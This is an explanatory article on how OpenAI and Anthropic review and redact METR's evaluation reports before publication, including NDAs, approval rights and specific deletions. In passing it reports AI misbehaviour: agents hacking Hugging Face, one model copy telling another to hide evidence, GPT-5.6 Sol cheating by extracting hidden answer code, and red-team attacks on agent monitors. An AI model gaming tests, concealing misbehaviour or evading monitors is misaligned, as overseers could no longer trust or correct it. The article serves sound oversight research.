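# How AI developers review and redact outside evaluation reports before publication

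## Why outside evaluation reports pass through the developer

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, finished evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's summary before METR could publish it, as METR (2026) disclosed in a note at the top of the post.

The step that OpenAI's team carried out is called prepublication review. A developer gives an outside evaluator access to a model and to non-public information. The evaluator tests the model and writes a report, which the developer reads before publication. Depending on their agreement, the developer may only comment on the report, or may remove passages or stop publication. The usual legal basis is a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids the evaluator to reveal the developer's non-public information without permission.

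Four evaluators come up most often. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a great deal of free model access from them. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while deceiving its overseers. The UK AI Security Institute is the British government's testing body and works with similar institutes abroad on shared guidance for evaluators. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is its American counterpart. OpenAI listed all four as partners in a statement that the OECD published, using the US body's older name, AI Safety Institute. More specialised groups also evaluate models. SecureBio, for instance, assessed the biological risks of GPT-5.6 Sol before release.

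### What evaluators receive

An evaluator usually starts with a model that the public cannot use. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of o3 received early checkpoints (versions saved during development) and launch candidates. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and a second version labelled "railfree", apparently without the usual safety restrictions. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering.

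Other material concerns the company more than the model. OpenAI answered a METR questionnaire about its risks and told METR about incidents inside the company, some of which involved one copy of the model instructing another to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Developers can also share training details. While preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR asked Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, more than two dozen questions and learned privately how scale and training had changed between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

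The largest documented handover of material to outside evaluators came after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they worked from about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted.

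An evaluator has to include some of what it learns this way in the report, because the conclusions depend on it. METR judged that the good behaviour of Opus 4.5 gave no strong assurance about Opus 4.6, partly because of what Anthropic had told it privately about scale and training. METR could not fully explain that judgment without revealing something Anthropic had said in confidence.

The problem grows with the depth of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

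- At AL1 the evaluator can put questions to the model and read its outputs, and receives only outline information about how the company built and tested it.
- AL2 adds partial access to the model's internals and more substantial information, such as the share of the training data that has dangerous uses.
- AL3 opens the internals fully and adds, among other things, the company's complete internal evaluation reports.

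Each step up in access lets the evaluator find dangers that questioning alone would miss, but also exposes more information that a competitor or an attacker could use. Log-probabilities, which become available at AL2, show the probability the model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment. They make test results more precise, but an analyst can also use them to infer the model's size and architecture. A table of figures in an appendix could therefore reveal a trade secret unintentionally.

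The levels measure how deep an evaluator's access to a model goes, which is only a rough guide to how sensitive the material is. Charnock and colleagues count raw chains of thought as the shallowest kind of access, yet developers guard them closely. Many evaluators also get far less than the upper levels describe. Apollo Research and the UK institute had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In another case, OpenAI gave METR only an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, a statement that is easy to publish because it contains so little information.

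Evaluators are asking for more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR called for investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR's *Updates* also list two three-week exercises in 2026 in which its staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents. A full account of such an exercise would also show readers how to evade the monitors.

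Very little of this can reach the public before a report appears. METR sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality, gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see the model's answers. It warns staff that even confirming that METR has no access to a model reveals information, and it tells them to use only public information when they comment on a developer. These practices protect developers' secrets and probably make developers more willing to share them. They also make the published report almost the only way for the public to learn what the evaluator found, so whoever controls its text has a great deal of control over what the public learns.

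### Four powers over the text

How much control the developer has depends on the agreement. The possibilities are easiest to compare on a single sentence, invented here, from a report on an imaginary model called Heron:

> Heron switched off its own activity log in 14 of 200 test runs, and since the company monitors only 30 per cent of internal sessions, we doubt that staff would notice in time.

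The sentence contains a test result, a figure that the company supplied in confidence, and a judgement that depends on both.

The developer's weakest power is to comment on a courtesy draft, which the evaluator sends to give notice and invite factual corrections, without asking for approval. The developer might reply that monitoring now covers 35 per cent of sessions, and the evaluator would check this and correct the number. If the developer asked the evaluator to remove "we doubt", the evaluator could decline and publish anyway. A courtesy draft on its own suits a report that contains no secrets, or one whose secrets the developer has already cleared.

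In a confidentiality check, the developer may remove confidential or hazardous information but has no say over conclusions. For example, a report might give the exact share of internal sessions that the developer monitors. That figure could help someone evade the monitor, so the sentence might be changed to "monitors only part of its internal sessions", which keeps the judgement and most of its support.

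If the developer must approve each non-public fact, it can withhold a detail simply because it is not public, without arguing that it is sensitive. The company could refuse to approve the 30 per cent figure, the admission that coverage is partial, and the 14 runs out of 200, since nobody outside has used Heron. The evaluator could still write "we doubt that staff would notice in time", but readers would have no facts by which to judge that doubt.

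The strongest power is approval of the whole text, also called an approval right or a veto. With this power, the company can withhold consent until the sentence reads "Heron sometimes switched off its activity log, and the company is extending its monitoring". It can also refuse consent permanently, so readers may never learn that anyone tested Heron.

A developer's power to refuse individual facts can come close to a veto, depending on where the evidence came from. If an evaluator relies mostly on public material, a developer that can only refuse individual facts cannot weaken the argument much. If nearly all the evidence came from inside the company, the developer can refuse enough facts to leave a report that no careful evaluator would want to publish. Deeper access therefore improves the evaluation but also gives the developer more control over the report.

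Agreements mix these powers, and developers can exercise less control in practice than the contract allows. OpenAI and METR had an informal understanding that the review of the GPT-5.6 Sol post was a confidentiality check, although OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company approved the non-public facts about itself and later received the full report as a courtesy draft.

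In its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR called it "very reasonable" for developers to check outside reports for accidental disclosure of intellectual property. The dispute is over how much power developers should have over the reports beyond that check.

### Where the findings appear

The four powers apply to reports that the evaluator writes and publishes, typically on its own website. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 such reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR marks 12 as partnerships with the developer and 3 as done without company involvement. Those three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that release their models for anyone to download. METR needed no private access to test them, so it had no confidential information to protect in its reports.

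Findings also appear in system cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and tests. The developer decides what goes in them. OpenAI told the OECD that it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", citing Apollo's scheming tests and METR's autonomy tasks for the o1 model. OpenAI also says that it supports outside assessors in publishing their own fuller accounts after a "confidentiality and accuracy review". Reviewing for accuracy gives a developer more grounds to object than reviewing for confidentiality alone, because it can dispute an evaluator's reading of a result as inaccurate without claiming that any secret is at stake.

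Some reports go only to the developer. METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report before it drafted the public one. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed thirty of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others.

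Redacting a developer's own risk report, in which it argues how much danger its models pose, is different from redacting an outside review of that report. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR, which had read the complete version, gave its opinion of the removals in its review, and Anthropic then reviewed METR's text before publication. Cuts to METR's review would limit what an outsider may tell the public about Anthropic, rather than what Anthropic tells the public about itself.

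### The starting point in 2023

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, and in early 2023 it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release. METR later described this work as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight, and it rejected the term "audit," though many people had understood the work that way. All of the work was under NDA, and METR had neither a right nor a responsibility to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies. There was also no formal expectation that the findings would inform deployment decisions.

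An evaluator that found something alarming could tell only the company, because it had no right to disclose the finding to anyone else. It also had no responsibility to disclose it, so the public could not take an evaluator's silence as a sign that it had found nothing alarming.

The testers also had limited access to the model. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which METR quotes, they had several early versions but could not fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples). They never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI wrote that reliably judging the released model's risky abilities would require further experiments with that version and with fine-tuning.

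METR needed the companies' permission to publish, and they evidently gave it for some of the findings, since METR's list includes a report on GPT-4 and Claude dated 17 March 2023. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post from May 2024, argued that outside tests can improve a company's own risk assessment even if the results stay private, but that they provide public accountability only if the evaluator can publish. The post added that METR seemed to have had no special access to new models since the first half of 2023. METR's next listed evaluation report, on OpenAI's GPT-4o, is dated 7 August 2024. When METR wrote its clarification, it still had no formal arrangement with any developer that guaranteed access, though it was discussing the possibility with several.

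## OpenAI's approval of METR's reports

Between August 2025 and June 2026, METR published four reports that OpenAI had to approve first. Three were evaluations of new models, and one was a review of OpenAI's safety experiments. METR disclosed the approval each time in a "note on independence" and used a footnote to say whether the review had affected its conclusions.

### GPT-5, August 2025

An evaluator can observe what a model does in a test but not how the company trained it, and some kinds of training make a test misleading. For example, if a developer penalised a model whenever it reasoned openly about cheating, the model might keep cheating but leave no sign of it in its reasoning. In its GPT-5 evaluation, METR therefore asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist" of questions about such possibilities. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading,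 according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

METR could also read the model's reasoning traces. OpenAI says in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that it has given METR and Apollo Research this access since GPT-5. An automated review of the traces found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that the increased access and better methods made the evaluation more meaningful than METR's evaluations of past models.

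OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists the GPT-5 report among the texts that outside testers published after OpenAI had reviewed them for confidentiality and accuracy. METR's Lucas Sato described what the review had cost in a comment on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. METR had redacted:

- further details of the assurance checklist, including its specific language;
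- some longer extracts from the reasoning traces;
- some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August, six days before publication.

Sato added that none of these redactions had any effect on METR's conclusions or tone.

The checklist wording is probably the most serious loss, because readers need the exact terms of an assurance to judge what it covers. METR's later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max summarises one of OpenAI's assurances as a statement that there was no "direct training pressure" on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. The word "direct" matters because training that rewards only well-behaved final answers could still indirectly teach a model to make its reasoning look well-behaved. A reader who has only METR's paraphrase cannot tell how OpenAI qualified its original answer, and has to trust that METR noticed any qualification that mattered.

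The other two redactions are harder to judge from outside. With longer extracts, readers could have checked METR's interpretation of the shorter ones in context. The missing context on the interim report might have been administrative detail, or it might have shown how the findings developed during the last week, when OpenAI already had a version of them.

### The gpt-oss review, October 2025

METR next wrote about gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can download it and retrain it for harmful purposes, and the developer cannot recall it. OpenAI therefore did this retraining itself before release, which it called malicious fine-tuning, to find out whether an attacker could push the model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. "High" is a danger level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy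 on severe risks.

OpenAI asked METR and other outside reviewers to criticise the method used in these experiments. METR did not repeat the experiments itself. OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of its research paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests on a retrained version of an older model, o4-mini. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it concerned catastrophic risk, improved the testing, and was feasible within 14 business days. METR's review did not cover whether OpenAI should release the weights at all.

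METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table lists eight as adopted and one of the high-urgency items as only partially addressed. METR wrote in its note on independence that its nondisclosure agreement required it to share the post with OpenAI "for review and approval", but it did not name a team.

The partially addressed item led to the most informative edit in any of the four texts. METR had asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High and to justify the role of ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. An earlier model, o3, was already close to the High threshold and had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. Nobody outside OpenAI could say what High meant if it didn't mean beating experts on all four tests. If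 it did mean that, ProtocolQA alone was keeping models below the threshold, so its quality mattered a great deal.

OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that weighs test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds it had fixed before seeing the results. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them, or how it had registered them.

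In its draft, METR had discussed this response partly by comparing the published paper with the early draft that OpenAI had given it. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison, saying it considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential. METR did so and disclosed the deletion in a footnote, where it called the deletion the one "material edit" and said that the conclusions and takeaways had not changed.

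Readers can therefore tell from METR's footnote that METR saw differences worth mentioning between the two versions, but not what they were. OpenAI might have dropped a criterion that it stated in the draft, which would look like a retreat from a public commitment. It might equally have added an explanation in response to METR's advice, which would look like a modest improvement.

OpenAI had a reasonable interest in the rule. Reviewers are most useful when they see unfinished work, and a company that expects them to publish every change will show its drafts later or not at all. But the rule covers everything in a draft, whether or not disclosure would hurt anyone, and METR mentions no particular secret in its footnote that the comparison would have revealed. The loss is also large in a review of this kind, because comparing a draft with the final version is the most direct way to find out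 whether a company acted on the advice it received.

The criticism stayed in METR's report because METR could support it from the published paper. METR wrote that OpenAI had published neither clear criteria nor a justification for them, and that it hoped OpenAI would open its thresholds to outside scrutiny. A month later, OpenAI wrote in its post on external testing that the reviewers had highlighted "decision-relevant gaps which were addressed" through the feedback process. Readers can check that account against METR's report, which shows that OpenAI had only partly closed one of the six most urgent gaps.

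### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025

METR returned to testing a model directly in November 2025, and the work took about two weeks. It received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November, access to visible reasoning a day later, and a second version on 7 November. On 10 November OpenAI answered the most critical parts of the assurance checklist. On 12 November it warned METR that a bug might have affected the second version, which was by then the final one, and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report for review on 14 November and published on 19 November, so OpenAI's review took at most five days.

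This time METR named the reviewers in its note on independence. It wrote that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval" because METR had received sensitive information. METR did not list individual edits, but it wrote that the review had not led it to change its conclusions, takeaways or tone, or to make any other changes it considered problematic. The published text contains two short excerpts of raw reasoning, so OpenAI's reviewers evidently did not object to all such material.

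One step in the report shows how a conclusion can depend on non-public information. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. To estimate how high this figure could go in the following six months, METR projected the trend of OpenAI's past models forward.

For the projection, METR had to guess how long before release OpenAI might have been using equally capable models internally. If it had been using them, OpenAI was further along the trend than the release date implied. METR assumed a lead of 60 days before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR adopted 20 hours as a cautious upper bound, a level it still considered too low for the catastrophic risks it was studying.

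OpenAI then gave METR confidential information relevant to the assumption, and METR reported that it supported the 20-hour bound. Readers can follow every step except this last one. If the information had shown a lead of many months, METR might have had to conclude that the risk was higher than its public data suggested. OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing that conclusion because it would have depended on OpenAI's confidential information.

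METR also relied on OpenAI's assurances, including that OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the model's capabilities. METR published a table summarizing these assurances and stated that it was assuming they were true without having verified them.

### GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026

Seven months later, the same OpenAI team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reused its November footnote almost word for word but called the work an "evaluation" instead of a "pilot", which suggests that the arrangement was becoming routine.

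METR depended more heavily on OpenAI's information this time, because its own main test had stopped giving a usable answer. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any public model it had evaluated on the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon then varied enormously with the treatment of these attempts:

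| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | about 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based that judgement on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

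METR also found the incidents that OpenAI had told it about somewhat reassuring. OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model behaving badly in fairly obvious ways, which suggested that the monitoring would catch worse tendencies too. METR warned that fewer incidents with future models might mean only that the models had learned to avoid detection, and that ordinary pre-release testing could not settle the question. Much of the evidence for this part of the report came from inside OpenAI, and METR could not have replaced it with more tests of its own.

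As in November, METR said that the review had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone, and it did not list the smaller edits.

### What OpenAI's contracts allow

OpenAI described its general policy in the post on external testing, which appeared on 19 November 2025, the same day as METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI said there that its review for confidentiality and accuracy includes approval of the text. The appendix contains excerpts from its agreements with testers, which OpenAI called illustrative. METR's contract may therefore differ, but the excerpts are the best public evidence of the terms OpenAI asks for.

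Under one excerpt, a tester may publish its work only if the use is non-commercial, the text discloses no confidential information without written permission, and OpenAI has approved it in writing. A tester that removed all confidential information would still need approval, and the excerpt doesn't limit OpenAI's reasons for withholding it. Of the four powers described earlier, this is approval of the whole text.

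The broad definition of confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, and any work the tester produced using that model. Each version or snapshot counts as a separate model. If METR's agreement follows this pattern, the release of GPT-5.6 Sol ended confidentiality for METR's results on the final version, but not for its results on the "railfree" version, which OpenAI never released to the public. The definition also lets OpenAI decide when a finding stops being confidential, because OpenAI decides when to release the model. If OpenAI cancelled a release after an alarming test, the results would stay confidential.

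Another excerpt, apparently from a different kind of agreement, ends confidentiality for most information after two years but protects trade secrets for as long as they remain secret. Models improve so quickly that a finding blocked for two years would probably concern a model that few people still used. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Less than a year later, its standard method produced an estimate of more than 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, though that figure was shaky.

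One of the excerpts makes the agreement's own terms confidential. An evaluator bound by such a clause would need OpenAI's permission even to tell readers what kind of review it had accepted. OpenAI has given such permission, for example before the Hugging Face investigation of August 2026, when it agreed that METR and Redwood Research could describe the general scope and terms of their work.

In May 2026, OpenAI's playbook recommended that outside evaluators explain in their reports what they tested, how much compute they allowed, and how they checked for cheating and similar distortions, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". The recommended details do not include the developer's review of the report or any resulting changes.

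### The informal understanding and the legal right

METR and OpenAI had informally agreed on a confidentiality check that was much narrower than these contract terms. METR described this informal agreement in its footnotes on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, and each time added that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information.

For example, suppose METR had instead concluded from the same confidential incident reports that OpenAI's monitoring was missing serious misbehaviour. Under the informal understanding, OpenAI could have asked METR to leave out details of the incidents or the monitoring system, but METR would still have published the conclusion. Under its legal right, OpenAI could have blocked the conclusion too. METR could then have published only the parts of the evaluation based on public information, such as its tests of the released model,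 and those parts alone might have looked reassuring.

The understanding was also informal, so a new legal team or a worse finding could have led OpenAI to rely on the contract instead, and METR would have had no obvious remedy. OpenAI's public policy already describes the review more broadly than METR does, since it includes checking factual accuracy. METR accordingly told readers not to treat either evaluation as robust formal oversight or as accountability the public could rely on.

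METR accepted these terms mainly to get access. It argued that developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders without the outsiders passing them on, and a developer that could not check the resulting report would presumably share less. METR also wanted to work out what outside evaluations should cover and how they should work without the added friction of a formal oversight relationship. Sato similarly thought the GPT-5 review was reasonable for a public report that METR had not intended as a formal instrument of oversight.

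These are good reasons for an experiment. The evaluations of GPT-5 and its successors used reasoning traces and company assurances that METR could not have obtained by testing public models, and METR told readers plainly about the arrangement's weakness. The reasons become less persuasive as the arrangement becomes routine, because companies and the public may come to treat the reports as oversight, even though METR says they are not.

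The power to block conclusions can also shape a report even if no one uses it. METR's assurance covers the changes it made in response to OpenAI's review, but not criticisms that an author left out of the first draft or wording that an author softened because the company's communications team would read it. METR also needs OpenAI's cooperation to test the next model. An evaluator in that position might soften a report without noticing, and comparing the submitted draft with the published version would not reveal it.

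The published reports are some evidence that METR did not severely censor itself, because they include material that an organisation mainly anxious to please OpenAI would have left out. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a record rate, and it disclosed the attempts at concealment that OpenAI had told it about. It also repeated its complaint about OpenAI's thresholds after OpenAI had twice failed to satisfy it.

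METR's main conclusions, however, were favourable to OpenAI. It judged that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed low risks of the kinds it studied and that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the Critical threshold. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI has never had to decide whether to approve a report in which METR called a new OpenAI model dangerous, so the informal understanding has held only in cases where OpenAI had little reason to break it. Of the edits METR has described, the only one it called material removed evidence from a passage criticising OpenAI.

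The Hugging Face investigation gives another reason for caution. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the agreed description of its scope and terms. It also gave other feedback, and METR and Redwood edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They described this as feedback rather than a demand, and outside comments often improve a draft. But METR had specifically said that it did not change tone after the reviews of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol.

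Other agreements set different approval terms. For the Frontier Risk Report of early 2026, OpenAI approved only individual facts about itself. Anthropic had an explicit right to veto an October 2026 review of part of its risk report, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

METR does not appear to have published a report on a GPT-6 model. In November 2026, the latest OpenAI model listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. METR may still have tested a GPT-6 model, since its list also omits GPT-5.4, and OpenAI cites a METR evaluation of that model. In that evaluation, the estimated time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about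 6 when METR stopped counting successes the model had obtained by cheating.

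## Anthropic's publication review of METR's reviews

Anthropic also reads METR's texts before publication. Most of these are reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports, whereas METR's reports on OpenAI mainly describe tests of new models. Anthropic gives METR more information than the public receives, and METR critiques the risk report's argument. Because the two organisations have a mutual NDA, Anthropic reviews the critique before METR can publish it.

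Anthropic therefore has some control over criticism of its own reasoning. But an objection can disappear from METR's text either because Anthropic had it removed or because Anthropic corrected its own report so that the objection no longer applies.

### The pilot in 2025

METR published its first review of this kind on 28 October 2025. It covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that helped cause a catastrophe. The report was practice for duties that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy on severe risks, might impose later.

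METR received a draft on 20 August. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the argument and the planned redactions, as long as it revealed nothing confidential. METR asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist like the one it had used for GPT-5. This time METR published the list of assurances it requested, but Anthropic's answers stayed private.

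In one of those answers, Anthropic first indicated that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR wrote in its published review that, according to Anthropic's private answers, training had put limited pressure on the models to hide misaligned reasoning. A company that used the review to protect its reputation might have objected to that sentence, but Anthropic had less reason to object because it had since published related information in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5.

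Anthropic did not change METR's text and agreed to link to it as it stood. METR described an informal understanding, like the one it had with OpenAI, that Anthropic would review the text only for confidentiality. Anthropic could also easily accept the main conclusion, since METR agreed that the risk was low.

### The review of the Opus 4.6 report

The next review concerned Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR set out the process in an appendix:

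- **11 February 2026:** Anthropic shared a draft of its report, including proposed redactions, with a small team at METR. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a joint Slack channel and in comments on the document.
- **25 February:** METR sent Anthropic a draft of its critique.
- **3 March:** Anthropic sent METR a revised risk report.
- **4 March:** METR submitted two critiques for publication review, one of the original report and one of the revised report.
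- **12 March:** METR published both.

The formal review took at most eight days, but Anthropic had seen a draft of the critique a week before it began.

The publication review led to one change. METR rephrased a minor issue to reveal less about how scale and training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR counted this as the only redaction and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information.

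The issue was that Anthropic took reassurance from the model's similarity to Opus 4.5, and METR doubted this reasoning, partly because of private information. Readers cannot see how large the changes from Opus 4.5 were. METR was being cautious if they were modest, but if they were very large, Anthropic's argument was weak and METR may have been generous in calling the issue minor.

Anthropic let METR publish other awkward facts that it had shared privately. Anthropic's scan of its training environments for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4 per cent of them. Anthropic had also found methodological problems in its tests of whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported, which was mildly reassuring, but METR added that the problems made it slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's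 other experiments. These disclosures suggest that Anthropic mostly just checked for confidential information, although it had the power to do much more.

### How two permissions make a veto more costly

Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review. METR said this was because the process was still a pilot, and that it aimed to limit future publication reviews to redactions. METR was allowed to disclose whether its review had been redacted, and to say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report. These permissions made it harder for Anthropic to redact or block the review without the public noticing.

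Without the second permission, Anthropic could veto a review with few consequences. METR would finish its critique, Anthropic would refuse consent, and the public would never learn that the review existed. METR might decline to work with Anthropic again, but it could not explain why.

If METR announced in February that it was reviewing the report and had published nothing by June, journalists and other researchers would ask why, and many would assume that METR had found something alarming. That suspicion would probably hurt Anthropic more than the publication of an ordinary critique would. The March review contained many objections but agreed that the risk was very low, so blocking it would have made Anthropic look worse than the review did.

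If METR's findings had been bad enough, however, such as a conclusion that a model was likely to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic might have preferred months of suspicion to a detailed public account. The permission therefore protects moderate criticism better than it protects the findings that the public most needs to see.

It also depends on METR using it before any dispute begins. METR said it was allowed to say that a review was under way, but did not mention being allowed to announce a veto or give the reasons for it. After a veto, METR might have been able to say only that it had been reviewing the report, and outsiders could not easily have told the veto from a long delay.

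METR's right to disclose redactions discourages Anthropic from cutting parts of a review. If readers know that METR removed something at Anthropic's request, they won't assume they have the whole critique, so Anthropic has a reason to remove only what it can defend. But METR would naturally put this notice in the review itself, so a veto of the whole text would block the notice too.

### The critical review of May 2026

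METR's next review, published on 8 May 2026, was a harder test of these terms. It examined the part on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The danger is that a model could take over AI researchers' work, and AI would then advance faster than people could manage. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

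Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought it could.

METR wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It gave several reasons, which METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* sets out in detail:

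- The lowest answer an employee could choose was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50 per cent chance. Someone who put the chance at 1 per cent and someone who put it at 49 per cent would have ticked the same box.
- Anthropic introduced the survey as one of its main inputs for ruling a danger level in or out, and the table containing the crucial question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could nudge employees towards lower estimates.
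- Five employees had at first given more worrying answers. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, which could have biased the results towards lower risk.
- The argument addressed only full automation. AI could also speed up research dangerously if it ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted one of the five employees as a no, even though that person had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR suggested saying instead that, after follow-up, fifteen participants put the chance below 50 per cent and one did not directly answer.

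METR knew about the missing answer only because Anthropic had told it in private correspondence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, or used its narrower right to redact sensitive information by arguing that individual survey responses were confidential. METR reported that Anthropic made no redactions.

METR corrected a factual claim in an official safety document and told the public that Anthropic's main evidence was weak. This is good evidence that Anthropic would tolerate embarrassment. OpenAI, by comparison, had asked METR to remove evidence from a critical passage in the gpt-oss review.

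But publication does not show how Anthropic would respond to a finding that its models were dangerous. In the same summary, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It agreed largely because of outside evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any risky field of research during months of public use. METR wrote that without this evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information and might have classed some of its objections as critical. METR calls an objection critical only if it is serious enough to make METR disagree with a report's key conclusion. It classed no objections as critical in its October 2025, March 2026 or May 2026 reviews.

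The timing also made the criticism less damaging to Anthropic. Opus 4.6 had been public for months, so the review could not delay its release. METR noted that neither the report nor its review applied to a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. A similar critique a week before a major launch would have given Anthropic a much stronger reason to use its veto.

The record also doesn't show everything that happened before the final text. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April and the finished versions on 27 April. Anthropic could respond at each stage, and METR changed its view on at least one point. In March, METR was very uncertain how much pressure the follow-ups put on employees. By May, METR had read summaries of the conversations and said it had no reason to expect strong pressure. New evidence is a good reason to soften a criticism, but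 readers have to take METR's word that the summaries justified the change.

### Revision and redaction

METR dropped far more objections because Anthropic revised its reports than because of publication review:

| METR's review | Changes from publication review | Objections after Anthropic's revisions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | None | 6 significant and 17 minor became 3 and 9 |
| March 2026 | One minor issue rephrased | 2 significant and 6 minor removed |
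| May 2026 | None | 1 significant and 1 minor removed |

The 2025 figures understate how much changed, because METR also added some new issues between drafts.

Redacting a review always leaves readers with less information, but revising the report it criticises can leave them better informed. In the first version of its Opus 4.6 report, for example, Anthropic looked for the origins of dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for successful behaviour. METR objected that such goals could also arise in other stages, and removed the objection after Anthropic revised its report. If Anthropic had instead used its publication review to delete the objection, the gap in the argument would have remained and readers would not have been warned about it.

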